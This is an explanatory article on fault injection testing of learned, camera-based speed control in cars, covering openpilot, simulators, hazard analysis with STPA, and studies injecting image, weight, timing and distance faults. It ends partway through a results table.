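# Fault injection for testing learned, camera-based speed control in cars

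## How a camera-based speed controller works, and what injecting a fault into it means

Fault injection is a testing method in which engineers deliberately corrupt part of a system, in reality or in simulation, and observe how the whole system responds. It began with electronic hardware and spread to software, and researchers now apply it to cars that control their own speed. The function under test is adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. Many cars detect that vehicle with a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers, called weights, that a training process has adjusted on example data. Engineers cannot check the network's rule for recognising a car line by line, because nobody wrote that rule down.

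Such cars belong to Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers who inject faults therefore study both whether a corrupted controller puts the car in danger and whether the warnings, the automatic brakes and the driver avert that danger in time.

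### One control cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph and comes up behind another doing 30. A camera behind the windscreen takes a picture of the road. A neural network converts this picture and a few earlier ones into a handful of estimates, including the distance to the car ahead and its speed. A planner, which is ordinary software, uses those estimates and the driver's set speed to calculate an acceleration for the next few seconds. The last stage turns the acceleration into a throttle or brake command. The car slows slightly, the gap changes, and the camera takes a new picture.

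Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, describe a recent version of such a chain. They started from openpilot, the open-source driver assistance system on which most of the studies discussed below rely. Its network takes in eight pairs of camera frames spaced 0.2 seconds apart. A block of about 353 million weights condenses them, and smaller output stages then produce a planned path and an estimate of the car ahead. To set the speed, Gao and colleagues added a rule that picks the lowest of three values:

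v* = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead)

Here v_set is the speed for an open road, v_curve is the highest speed that keeps the sideways force in the coming bend within a limit, and v_lead is the speed that openpilot's car-following rule allows behind the estimated vehicle. If the network overestimates the gap, v_lead rises. Once v_lead exceeds the other two values, the car ahead no longer affects the speed.

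Each command changes the next camera image, so the controller and the road form a closed loop. Tests that score single frames without this feedback can be badly misleading about how a system will drive. Gao and colleagues compared their retrained openpilot with AutoVLA, another driving network, in both kinds of test. On a benchmark where a network's plans don't affect what comes next, the retrained openpilot scored 88.7 and AutoVLA 89.2. In a closed-loop simulator with a top score of 1, they scored 0.907 and 0.185. Part of that gap comes from training, since only the retrained openpilot had been trained in that simulator.

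### openpilot and the simulators

Comma.ai sells a small camera device that plugs into an existing car and runs openpilot, which steers the car and, on many models, controls its speed. TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports the company's own figures of more than 30,000 drivers, over 350 vehicle models and about 402 million miles. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened the investigation in September 2026 after five crashes. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the crashes killed three people and injured eleven. NHTSA has not yet verified whether openpilot was active in each crash.

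Researchers favour openpilot because they can read its code, change it and run it on a desktop computer. The network at its centre is less transparent because it is comma.ai's proprietary model, as *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) notes. When *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) appeared, openpilot took the position and speed of the car ahead mainly from the vehicle's radar and had only recently added camera estimates of distance. Results from that period therefore concern a different chain from the one described above.

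In desktop tests, a simulator replaces the road. It draws the picture the camera would have taken, sends it to openpilot, moves the simulated car according to the command it gets back, and draws the next picture. Two open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, recur in this literature. CARLA is more widely used, but comma.ai has adopted MetaDrive as the official simulator for openpilot. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive because it needed a Python environment that CARLA did not support. MetaDrive has no direct setting for weather or light, and when they changed the lighting with outside software, openpilot drove worse before they had injected anything, so road friction was the only condition they could vary.

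### A chain of parts or a single network

The cycle above is modular. One part estimates quantities with names and units, and passes them to another part that plans. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing this design with end-to-end learning, in which a network learns from human driving to output driving actions directly. They expect the result to be simpler and to improve steadily with more data and computing power.

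openpilot contains both designs, and the driver chooses. Its release notes *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced an Experimental mode, in which the car drives at the speed that the network predicts a human would choose, slowing for turns and stopping at traffic lights. The default, Chill mode, kept a hand-written rule for following the car ahead, and still had it in 2025 when *openpilot 0.10* removed the separate planner from Experimental mode. By March 2026, according to *openpilot 0.11*, the network's explicit estimates of lane lines and other cars served the end-to-end mode only for the display and for a fallback based on the car ahead. Among people running comma.ai's test builds, Experimental mode had become the more popular of the two.

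A modular chain contains a distance in metres, which a tester can overwrite and compare with the true gap. An end-to-end network may contain no such number, in which case the tester has to corrupt the image, the network's weights or the final command, and has no simple way to state how large the error was. Results from overwriting a distance therefore apply to the modular design and may not carry over to end-to-end networks.

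Some evidence suggests that the explicit estimate still prevents many front collisions. Gao and colleagues tested their retrained openpilot in 433 scenes that software had reconstructed from real roads. The car was at fault for a front collision in about 15 scenes with the lead-vehicle limit in place and in 76 without it. But their retraining never taught the network to slow down, so the limit would probably matter less for a network that had learned to brake.

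### Fault, error, failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a network weight corrupted in memory. If the network's calculation depends on that weight, the fault may cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. For example, the network may estimate that the car ahead is 58 m away when it is 20 m away. The error becomes a failure if it affects the system's outward behaviour, in this case if the controller does not brake. In a speed controller, a failure is usually called a malfunction. A malfunction can lead to a hazard, such as following too closely, and a hazard can lead to an accident, such as a crash.

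Any of these steps may fail to happen. The changed weight may hardly affect the output, or a correct estimate from the next picture may replace the wrong one before the planner acts on it. A wrong distance estimate also does no harm on an empty road.

The 58 m figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who added errors directly to the network's output rather than corrupting a weight. They added 10 m at long range, 15 m closer in and 38 m once the true gap fell below 20 m, based on earlier measurements of how far certain printed patterns on the back of a car shift a network's distance estimate. The planner does the same arithmetic with 58 m whatever produced it, so the later steps would be the same if a damaged weight gave that reading. Chen and colleagues added the errors directly because many patterns never mislead the network. Their results therefore describe the effects of an error but not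 how often one would arise.

Three basic malfunctions of speed control follow from errors like this:

- **Unwanted acceleration.** The network loses the car ahead and the controller heads for the set speed. Chen and colleagues observed this at the very end of the approach, when the gap was down to about 2 m and openpilot no longer detected the car in front.
- **Missing or late braking.** The estimated gap is too long, or the estimated speed of the car ahead too high, and the planner finds no reason to slow down yet.
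- **Unwanted braking.** The estimated gap is too short, or the network reports a car that does not exist. Here the danger comes from behind.

All of these behaviors also occur in cars without faults. comma.ai's documentation page *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not stop in time for a vehicle that stops quickly, may occasionally brake unnecessarily, and on a curve may not detect a car in its own lane and may accelerate to the set speed.

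### Time to collision and headway time

Two ratios indicate how close a car is to hitting the car ahead. Time to collision is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. If a car doing 50 mph is 20 m behind a car doing 30 mph, the closing speed is 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, and the time to collision is 20 / 8.9, or about 2.2 seconds. Headway time is the same gap divided by the following car's speed. At 50 mph, or 22.4 metres per second, the headway time is 20 / 22.4, or about 0.9 seconds.

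Headway shows whether a car is tailgating, and time to collision shows whether it is approaching the car in front too fast. When both cars are doing 50 mph, the gap stays the same and time to collision has no finite value, but a headway of 0.9 seconds still leaves almost no room if the car in front brakes.

With the false distance of 58 m, the same calculations give a time to collision of 6.5 seconds and a headway of 2.6 seconds, which no longer indicate danger. Any device that uses the corrupted distance will work with those numbers.

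### The layers that should catch a malfunction

Cruise control is not itself meant to prevent crashes, and other layers of the car's design provide that protection. *Limitations and Warnings*, a section of Tesla's owner's manual, describes Tesla's cruise control as a comfort feature that is "not a collision warning or avoidance system".

Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a possible crash. In Chen and colleagues' version, the warning sounds when the time to collision is shorter than the time the driver would need to react and stop the car. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself when the time to collision is even shorter. How useful it is depends heavily on where it gets its distance measurement. In some cars it uses the same network output as the cruise control (a shared input), and in others it has its own sensor (an independent input). Some cars turn it off while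 a driver assistance system is active.

A third layer limits the commands themselves. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* requires that the driver can take back control of openpilot at once, and that the car never changes its motion too quickly for the driver to react. Software in the device that connects openpilot to the car enforces the second requirement by blocking commands outside a fixed range. Chen and colleagues copied that check into their simulation, with limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The check is good at stopping a sudden lurch, but it can't prevent a failure to brake, because a command to keep a steady speed is well inside the permitted range.

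The remaining safeguard is the driver, whose alertness comma.ai calls "necessary, but not sufficient". It uses a second camera system to watch for distraction. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that people need a fraction of a second to respond in the best case, but can need tens of seconds when a situation calls for thought. Chen and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 2.5 seconds for their simulated driver. In the running example, the cars close 22 m in that time but are only 20 m apart, so a driver who first notices the problem at that point hits the other car before touching the brake. The driver has to notice earlier that the car isn't slowing down as the gap shrinks, and there may be no warning on the dashboard.

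### Why ordinary test driving seldom reaches these layers

Before injecting any faults, Chen and colleagues ran openpilot 20 times through each of six situations that NHTSA lists as typical of the moments before a crash. The test car started each run at 50 mph. The table compares the smallest time to collision they report with the value at which the warning would sound.

| What happens ahead | Smallest time to collision (s) | Warning threshold (s) | Accidents in 20 runs |
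|---|---|---|---|
| Car holds 30 mph | 5.70 | 4.42 | 0 |
| Car speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 5.27 | 4.38 | 0 |
| Car slows from 40 to 30 mph | 3.71 | 4.39 | 1 |
| Car brakes suddenly from 30 mph to a stop | 0.85 | 3.24 | 10 |
| Another car cuts in | 2.33 | 3.90 | 1 |
| Nearer of two cars changes lane | 5.44 | 4.46 | 0 |

The six situations were chosen for their danger, yet in three of them the figure stays above the warning threshold, and the threshold for emergency braking is lower still. A test driver on a normal motorway would rarely meet even the mildest of them at this closing speed, and could finish a long programme of test drives without learning much about whether the brakes would have prevented a crash.

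The more serious problem is that testing how the layers cope with a wrong distance requires the error to occur while another car is close ahead. Wrong distances and close cars are each uncommon, so waiting for them to coincide on the road would be slow, and dangerous when they did. Fault injection introduces the error, and a trigger such as a gap below 80 m makes it occur when another car is close.

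### From circuit boards to cars

Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched what the machine did. Later they built equipment to bombard chosen areas of a board with radiation. They then found that software could imitate many hardware faults more cheaply, by overwriting memory or altering a value passed from one part of a program to another. A standard teaching example is a function that adds 20 to any number it receives, which is the same operation as adding 38 m to a distance.

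The effects of a fault are harder to predict in a car than in an ordinary program, where the tester corrupts a value and inspects the output. A corrupted value in the controller changes where the car is a second later, which changes the next camera image, the next estimate and the next command. The same corrupted value of 38 m can be harmless at one moment and lead to a crash at another.

comma.ai uses a close relative of the method on its own safety code. In mutation testing, a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks that the program's tests catch them. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company applies this to the tests for its command limits, and a new tool has cut the time for a run from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. That gives some assurance that the tests would expose a mistake in the limits. Whether the limits are the right ones for a car with a corrupted camera estimate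 is a separate matter.

Fault injection also differs from testing with hard scenes. For *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai ran its new network through 25 CARLA scenarios in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at various speeds. The developers left the system uncorrupted because they wanted to know how well a healthy network detects a difficult target. *Limitations* lists many more difficult conditions, including fog, glare, motorcycles and tunnel entrances. It also lists mud on the camera, which is a borderline case because the scene may be easy and the problem is with the sensor. A tester who smears or blanks part of the picture to imitate mud is injecting a fault.

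A difficult scene can also cause a crash that looks like the effect of a fault. In the sudden-stop situation, Chen and colleagues recorded ten accidents in 20 runs with no fault present, mostly because openpilot approached a curve too fast to stop when the car ahead braked. When a crash occurs in that situation with a fault active, only a comparison with the same drive without the injection can show whether the fault contributed.

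## Choosing which fault to inject, where and when

A fault model describes the fault a tester injects by specifying four things: the target (which value or component to corrupt), the size of the error, the trigger that starts it, and how long it lasts. For example, "While the true gap is under 20 m, add 38 m to the estimated distance" specifies all four. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) instead defines each test by location, type and time, with eight types for sensors: gain (multiplying every reading by a factor), offset (adding a constant), stuck-at, delay, noise, packet loss, drift and spike. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also includes the hazard that the tester expects to follow. This is useful because if the hazard doesn't occur, the tester learns that some part of the reasoning was wrong.

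The size of the error deserves more care than it often gets. Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021), in *SUFI*, injected faults into a cruise control running in a traffic simulator. They corrupted its estimate of the gap with this formula:

estimated gap = real gap × (1 + 0.75e)

The experiments varied e from 1 to 100 in steps of 1. For a car actually 20 m ahead, the smallest value gives a distance of 35 m and the largest gives 1,520 m. Of the 100 values, 88 put that car more than 200 m away, where a cruise control would hardly react to it. An average over the whole range therefore mostly reflects the controller losing the car ahead rather than misjudging the distance to it.

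Duration matters just as much. Maleki and Sangchoolie injected faults that lasted either one simulation step or until the end of the run. A controller that gets a new picture several times a second can often recover from the short fault, but it has no chance to recover from the long one.

### Where in the chain to put the fault

The earliest place to inject a fault is the camera image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit of 41 routines for corrupting images with effects such as dead pixels, a cracked lens, condensation and glare. Each routine has four severity levels, and the tester can schedule it in bursts of consecutive frames. The toolkit goes beyond the car industry's definition of a fault, including both dead pixels and fog because both degrade the image. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics,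 covers dead pixels but not fog. Fog comes under ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but still cannot cope with the conditions.

Corrupting the image bypasses only the lens and the sensor, so the rest of the processing chain runs as usual. But the tester can't choose the resulting distance error in metres. A smear on the image might add 30 m to the estimated distance or leave it unchanged.

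The next injection point is the network's own arithmetic. The network's weights stay in memory while it runs, so a flipped bit in a weight affects every picture until the network is reloaded. Activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates from each picture, last only until the next picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flip two bits at a time in the weights, because common error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit but not two. Such memory usually still detects the double error, so this fault model also assumes that the car keeps driving after the detection. *FaultGene* (2026) instead describes flipping bits in the registers of the processor and the graphics chip, which hold results briefly during a calculation. Such injections represent the effects of cosmic rays or a low supply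 voltage. They skip the physical process by which a disturbance in a circuit produces a wrong bit, and many real disturbances never produce one.

Further along, the tester can overwrite the network's estimate of an object's distance, speed or type. The tester can set the exact size of the error, which is why so many studies of speed control inject faults at this point. But the injection skips the camera and the network, so, as with Chen and colleagues' added metres, it does not show how often such an error would arise. The image also stays clean, so a safety monitor that checks for damaged images or odd behaviour inside the network would have nothing to detect, and injecting faults here would not be a fair test of that monitor.

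Corrupting the final throttle or brake command bypasses perception and planning. It can represent a bug in the control software, a garbled message to the brakes, or any earlier fault that would have produced the same command. It tests only the car's motion, the driver and any checks that come after the injection. Injecting the command after openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking bypasses those limits too.

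A timing fault delivers correct values late. *FaultGene* adds delays to the timestamps of sensor data, and the system discards frames that arrive too late. Maleki and Sangchoolie lengthened the interval between updates of their cruise control from 0.1 seconds to as much as 5.1 seconds. The distance error caused by a delay depends on the closing speed. At the running example's 8.9 metres per second, a distance that is half a second old is about 4.5 m too long. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, the old distance is still correct.

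*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of cloud software, notes that an artificial bug can be useful for testing without being representative of the bugs that remain in finished software. Whether it is representative depends on the change, its location, what activates it, the context and how the system then fails. The same distinction applies to cars. Overwriting a distance with 58 m gives a tester a useful fault, but showing that the fault is representative takes separate evidence about how cameras and networks behave.

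### Finding dangerous moments with a hazard analysis

The number of possible faults is enormous, and most occur when the car has nothing nearby to hit. A hazard analysis narrows down the moments worth testing. Studies in this field often use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

Older hazard analysis methods look for combinations of broken parts. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back to the component failures that could cause it. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) argues that many modern accidents involve no broken part, because software that does exactly what its programmers wrote can still do something dangerous. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) therefore treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the accidents to avoid and the hazards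 that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller, the commands it can give, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The controller also has a process model, its estimate of the current situation, which in a cruise control includes the distance to the car ahead.

The analyst then goes through the commands and looks for unsafe ones. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

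- the controller gives it when it shouldn't
- the controller fails to give it
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Every command is safe in some context, because engineers would have left out any command that was always unsafe. For example, braking is dangerous on an empty motorway but essential when approaching a stopped lorry.

Thomas made the search for contexts systematic. The analyst lists every combination of values of the variables that the hazards depend on, then decides for each whether giving or withholding the command would be hazardous. His example is a controller for train doors. Opening the doors is hazardous while the train is moving, and also when it has stopped away from a platform, unless there is an emergency.

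In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh applied the same routine to openpilot. For speed control they used headway time, with a safe minimum of roughly 2 to 3 seconds, and relative speed, which is the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead and is positive when the gap is closing. Hazard H1 is following too closely, and H2 is slowing to a stop with no car ahead. The table below merges their separate entries for the two commands.

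| Headway time | Gap closing? | Accelerating | Not accelerating | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe minimum or less | No | – | – | – | – |
| Safe minimum or less | Yes | H1 | – | – | H1 |
| Above safe minimum | No | – | H2 | H2 | – |
| Above safe minimum | Yes | H1 | – | – | H1 |

Some of the table's entries are unconvincing. Two cars both doing 50 mph with 0.9 seconds between them belong in the top row, where accelerating is not hazardous. But if the rear car accelerates even briefly, the gap starts closing and the row below applies. The bottom row, by contrast, lists even gentle acceleration towards a car 300 m away as hazardous. That entry makes sense only in a worst-case analysis, which is how Leveson and Thomas describe STPA. For speed control, more recent work by Zhao and colleagues uses only the row with a short headway and a closing gap.

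The tester uses that row almost word for word as a trigger, so the fault starts when the headway time is 2.5 seconds or less and the car is faster than the one ahead. Suppose again that a car is doing 50 mph and the one ahead 30. The condition first holds at a gap of 56 m, 6.3 seconds before the cars would touch if neither changed speed. The tester pairs this trigger with an error likely to produce the command in the table, such as an overestimate of the distance to the car ahead. Rubaiyat and colleagues kept a library of such pairs, and a script inserted each one into openpilot's code before a run.

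A trigger has to use the true gap. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context of an unsafe action describe the actual conditions, not the controller's model of them. Fault injection also has a practical reason for this rule. If the trigger used the corrupted distance, the false 58 m from the running example would give a headway of 2.6 seconds, so the trigger condition would no longer hold and the injection would stop.

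### Guided and random injections into openpilot

Rubaiyat and colleagues compared these guided triggers with random timing. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the team used version 0.4.2 of openpilot. The simulator that came with it modelled a straight road and produced no camera images, so the team added a small lane-detection program and fed it recorded photographs of roads. The results for corrupted images therefore apply to that program, not to openpilot's network.

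In each run the car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle, which behaved in one of five ways, from holding 40 mph to braking to a stop. The faults targeted the radar, the speed and steering sensors, the images, the detected lane position and the estimated distance to the car ahead. The researchers injected 1,128 faults in each of the five situations, 5,640 in all. They then repeated the whole set with the same targets but a random starting time.

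| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Injections attempted | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs ending in a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per active fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per attempted injection | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards with no alert | 402 | 877 |

Once a fault started, it led to a hazard in 35.8% of guided runs and 29.0% of randomly timed ones. Rubaiyat and colleagues concluded from this that guided triggers did relatively better, though they added that the idea needed more experiments. Random timing found more hazards per attempt, as the table's next row shows, because the trigger condition never arose in 1,962 guided runs and so the fault never started. Those runs still took about four and a half minutes each.

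That reversal isn't decisive either, because a tester could have avoided most of the wasted runs by first running each situation once without faults, then injecting faults only where the condition occurred.

A more serious problem is that the guided and random runs produced different mixtures of active faults. Errors in the detected lane position became active in 90% of guided attempts and nearly always led to a hazard. Radar detections of a car that wasn't there became active in only 25% of guided attempts and were much less dangerous. The guided average therefore gives more weight to the more dangerous faults. If every type of fault has the same weight as in the random runs, the guided rate falls from 35.8% to about 31%, and most of the advantage disappears.

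For speed control alone, guided injection had no advantage over random timing. Across radar faults, speed sensor faults and errors injected into the radar and camera distances simultaneously, 369 of 1,409 active guided faults (26%) ended in a hazard, compared with 726 of 2,460 (30%) with random timing. Guided injection's better overall figure came from steering and lane detection.

A guided fault lasted only while its trigger condition held, whereas a random fault continued to the end of the run. When the radar lost the car ahead, for instance, 8% of guided faults and 33% of random ones led to a hazard, but the longer duration of the random faults could easily explain the difference. The experiment changed two of the four choices in the fault model at once, start time and duration, so the results don't show which one mattered or that random moments are more dangerous.

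Zhao and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in 2026. They ran openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator and corrupted the network's weights, choosing bits the same way whether the fault was timed at random or triggered by context. With random timing, 31% of runs ended with the car too close to the one ahead. With the context-based trigger, 42.25% did, and the average time from fault to hazard fell from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. The random times were drawn from between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already fast and fairly close to the one ahead, so times drawn from the whole drive would probably have shown a larger gap. Front collisions rose only from 21.5% to 24.5%, which could be chance.

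When Zhao and colleagues picked the bits at random, only 0.5% of runs led to a following-distance hazard with either kind of timing. Good timing makes a harmful fault worse, but it has little effect on a fault that hardly changes the output. Searching for the harmful bits is a separate problem from choosing when to inject the fault.

### Missing alerts and a harmless camera error

openpilot gave no alert in 402 of the 1,316 guided runs that ended in a hazard, or 31%. In the other 914 an alert did come. The average interval between the first alert and the hazard ranged from 2.7 to 6.1 seconds across the situations, which Rubaiyat and colleagues compared with an average driver reaction time of 1.8 seconds. An average above 1.8 seconds doesn't mean that every driver would have had enough time, and it leaves out the 402 runs without an alert altogether. There were also 656 guided runs in which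 openpilot raised an alert and no hazard followed.

With random timing, 877 of 1,634 hazards (54%) came without an alert. Both sets used the same software and differed only in the timing, duration and resulting mixture of faults. A missed-alert rate therefore can't be quoted for openpilot without the fault model that produced it.

When Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, none of the 557 active guided faults or 980 random ones caused a hazard. The version they tested relied on radar for this distance and used the camera only to refine it. The errors did reach the controls, since only 22 of all 3,678 active guided faults left the car's commands unchanged, but their effect was too small to cause a hazard. When the radar distance was corrupted as well, hazards followed in 27% of guided and 33% of random cases.

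In a car that relies on its camera for distance, the same injection would alter the main distance measurement, so the result is no evidence that such a car would tolerate the error. Testers also have to check the injection point against the software version, because a variable with the same name may have much more influence on the car's behavior a few years later.

### DriveFI's search for the worst single fault

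An analyst fills in the few rows of a context table by judgement. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) replaced that judgement with a calculation for each frame of a drive. They applied their tool, DriveFI, to NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, two systems designed to drive without human supervision in limited conditions. Both combined cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser, so the results again apply only indirectly to camera-based cruise control.

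The calculation starts from a quantity called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it would hit something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The car counts as safe while δ, which is d_safe minus d_stop, is above zero. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 mph, a stopped vehicle is 52 m ahead, and comfortable braking is 5 m/s². Stopping takes 50 m, so δ is 2 m. If a fault adds 0.5 m/s to the speed, the stopping distance grows to 52.2 m and δ drops below zero. If the stopped vehicle were 100 m away, the same fault would hardly matter.

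A critical fault is one that turns a safe situation into an unsafe one. In symbols, the set of critical faults is

F_crit = { f : δ > 0 and δ̂_do(f) ≤ 0 }

where δ̂_do(f) is the predicted safety potential after fault f. One example in the paper begins when another car changes lanes in front of the test car and cuts δ from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment DriveFI changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The safety potential goes negative and the cars collide.

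Simulating every fault at every frame would take too long, so Jha and colleagues predicted the outcomes with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, such as throttle, speed and the position of obstacles, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. They based the arrows on how data flows through the driving software and linked the variables across three successive moments. They estimated the strengths of these connections from recorded runs, some fault-free and some with random faults.

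The "do" in the formula marks a value that the tester has imposed. In normal driving, a high throttle suggests that the road is clear, because the planner would not otherwise have commanded it, but this inference fails when a fault has forced the throttle open. The do operation therefore fixes the variable at its faulty value and deletes the arrows leading into it, but keeps those leading out. Variables that the fault cannot affect keep their values from the fault-free run. The network then gives the most likely speed and direction at the next moment, and the stopping distance and new δ are calculated from these using the laws of motion.

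Jha and colleagues ran this search on three city drives with Apollo. They considered 41 types of single-frame fault at each of the 2,400 frames in a drive, or 98,400 possible faults per drive, and estimated that simulating them all would take 615 days. The search selected 561 faults across the three drives in under four hours. Simulating those took about 54 more hours and confirmed 460 (82%) as hazards, meaning that the car came within 1 m of an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 m from the centre of the lane. Some false alarms are to be expected, since a negative δ means only that the car can no longer stop comfortably.

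The confirmed faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. The search found no critical fault on one drive, where there was no vehicle in the car's own lane. On another, the vulnerable frames were those in which the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. The most frequent target was the throttle. The search never chose the camera's classification of objects, probably because Apollo combined it with lidar data before acting on it. Radar had similarly made the camera's distance estimate unimportant in the 2018 version of openpilot.

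The paper contrasts this with 5,000 random injections over several weeks, none of which caused a hazard. But the random injections didn't draw on the same list of faults, and 2,400 of them were bit flips in the graphics chip running NVIDIA's system, on which the Bayesian search never ran. About one in 640 faults on Apollo's list caused a confirmed hazard, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have produced about eight. The search was clearly much faster than random injection, but comparing 460 with zero exaggerates the difference.

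The duration of the error also mattered. In other test series, Jha and colleagues held an error for 10 to 100 frames in a row, and a few of those runs ended in hazards. In one, the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames and the car had no time left to stop.

### Why the worst case is not a frequency

The figure of 82% is easy to misread as the chance that a fault in Apollo causes a hazard. It is the success rate of the search. The overall chance of a hazard, given that some fault has occurred, depends on two things:

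P(hazard) = Σ P(f, s) × P(hazard | f, s)

The sum runs over every fault f and every driving situation s in which it might occur. P(f, s) is how often that combination arises among real faults, and P(hazard | f, s) is the probability that it causes a hazard. A worst-case search looks for combinations with a high P(hazard | f, s) and ignores P(f, s). If all the faults on Apollo's list in all three drives were equally likely, the 460 confirmed hazards would give a rate of about 0.16%, some 500 times lower than 82%. Any hazards the search missed would raise that rate. But there is no reason to think the faults are equally likely, or that three short simulated drives resemble a year of traffic.

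Random injection estimates a real frequency only if the tester draws faults and situations in the proportions in which they occur on the road. The 29.0% from random timing in openpilot depends on the list of faults that Rubaiyat and colleagues drew up, which had 980 errors in the camera distance and 20 cases of radar jamming.

A tester can pick dangerous combinations more often than they occur and then scale the results back down. The scaling requires the real frequencies, which neither study had. DriveFI did show that a single wrong value lasting one frame was enough to cause a collision in Apollo's simulated drives.

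## Simulated drives with no safety monitor

To measure how many accidents a warning or an automatic brake prevents, researchers first need to know how many would happen without it. They can find out by injecting faults into a simulated car that has a controller but no safety monitor and no driver ready to step in. For all the experiments covered here, researchers describe a driving network, a controller and a simulated road, but nothing that monitored the network during the drives. Few report switching a monitor off. One group did test an emergency steering function, and another used openpilot, which has its own alerts. Most of the simulated cars also steer themselves, and some navigate through a town, so the evidence on speed control is often indirect.

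### Damaged images and late commands

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, describe an early tool of this kind. They first presented it in 2018, and it is now mainly of historical interest. The car drove through a simulated town in CARLA, and a single network turned the picture from a forward-facing camera into driving commands. The tool could inject four classes of fault:

- Data faults change a sensor reading, such as the camera image, or a measurement such as the car's speed.
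- Hardware faults flip bits, or hold them at a fixed value, in processors, sensors and communication links.
- Timing faults delay data, lose it or deliver it in the wrong order.
- Machine learning faults add noise to the network's weights.

The classes overlap, since a flipped bit in the memory that holds a weight belongs to two of them.

Jha and colleagues measured the share of trips that the car completed in time, the traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation. A car that stops dead after a fault commits no violations, so it scores perfectly on the per-kilometre measures even though it never arrives. These measures also depend on how much of each kilometre the car drove with a fault active, so they can't be compared directly with a hazard rate given a fault.

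With damaged images, trip completion and violations both varied more from one scenario to the next. Jha and colleagues published these preliminary results as charts, without exact rates. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, give numbers for a similar set-up. Without faults, their car completed 96 of 120 trips through two simulated towns. They then altered every camera image in one of four ways, using other researchers' algorithms for misleading neural networks. With these alterations, the car completed 97, 62, 20 and 0 of 120 trips. In the worst case, it turned off the road almost at once on every trip. These figures show how much altered images can impair driving, but mud and dead pixels are not designed to mislead a network.

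AVFI's clearest result was that violations per kilometre rose significantly when Jha and colleagues delayed the network's output by up to 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulation's 15 frames per second. In the running example, where a car doing 50 mph is 20 m behind one doing 30 mph, a two-second delay means the gap shrinks by 18 m before the rear car acts on what its camera saw.

Shorter delays can matter too. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing a stream of traffic at a junction without lights. Delaying the car's information by about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. The crossing vehicles travelled at up to 54 km/h, so the longer delay could make the controller's estimate of their position wrong by up to 8.7 m. In the running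 example, the same delay would make the estimated distance to the car ahead wrong by about 5 m, because only the closing speed counts.

### Corrupted neurons and corrupted weights

Piazzesi and colleagues also injected faults inside the network. They replaced either a weight or a neuron's output (its activation) with a random number from a chosen range. They repeated the injection at every step of the drive and ran 20 trips with each setting.

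| What they corrupted | Range of injected values | Trips completed | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | ±1,000 | 4 of 20 | 16 |
| One neuron | ±10,000 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | ±50 | 5 of 20 | 14 |
| One neuron in every layer | ±100 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| One weight | ±1,000 | 16 of 20 | 3 |
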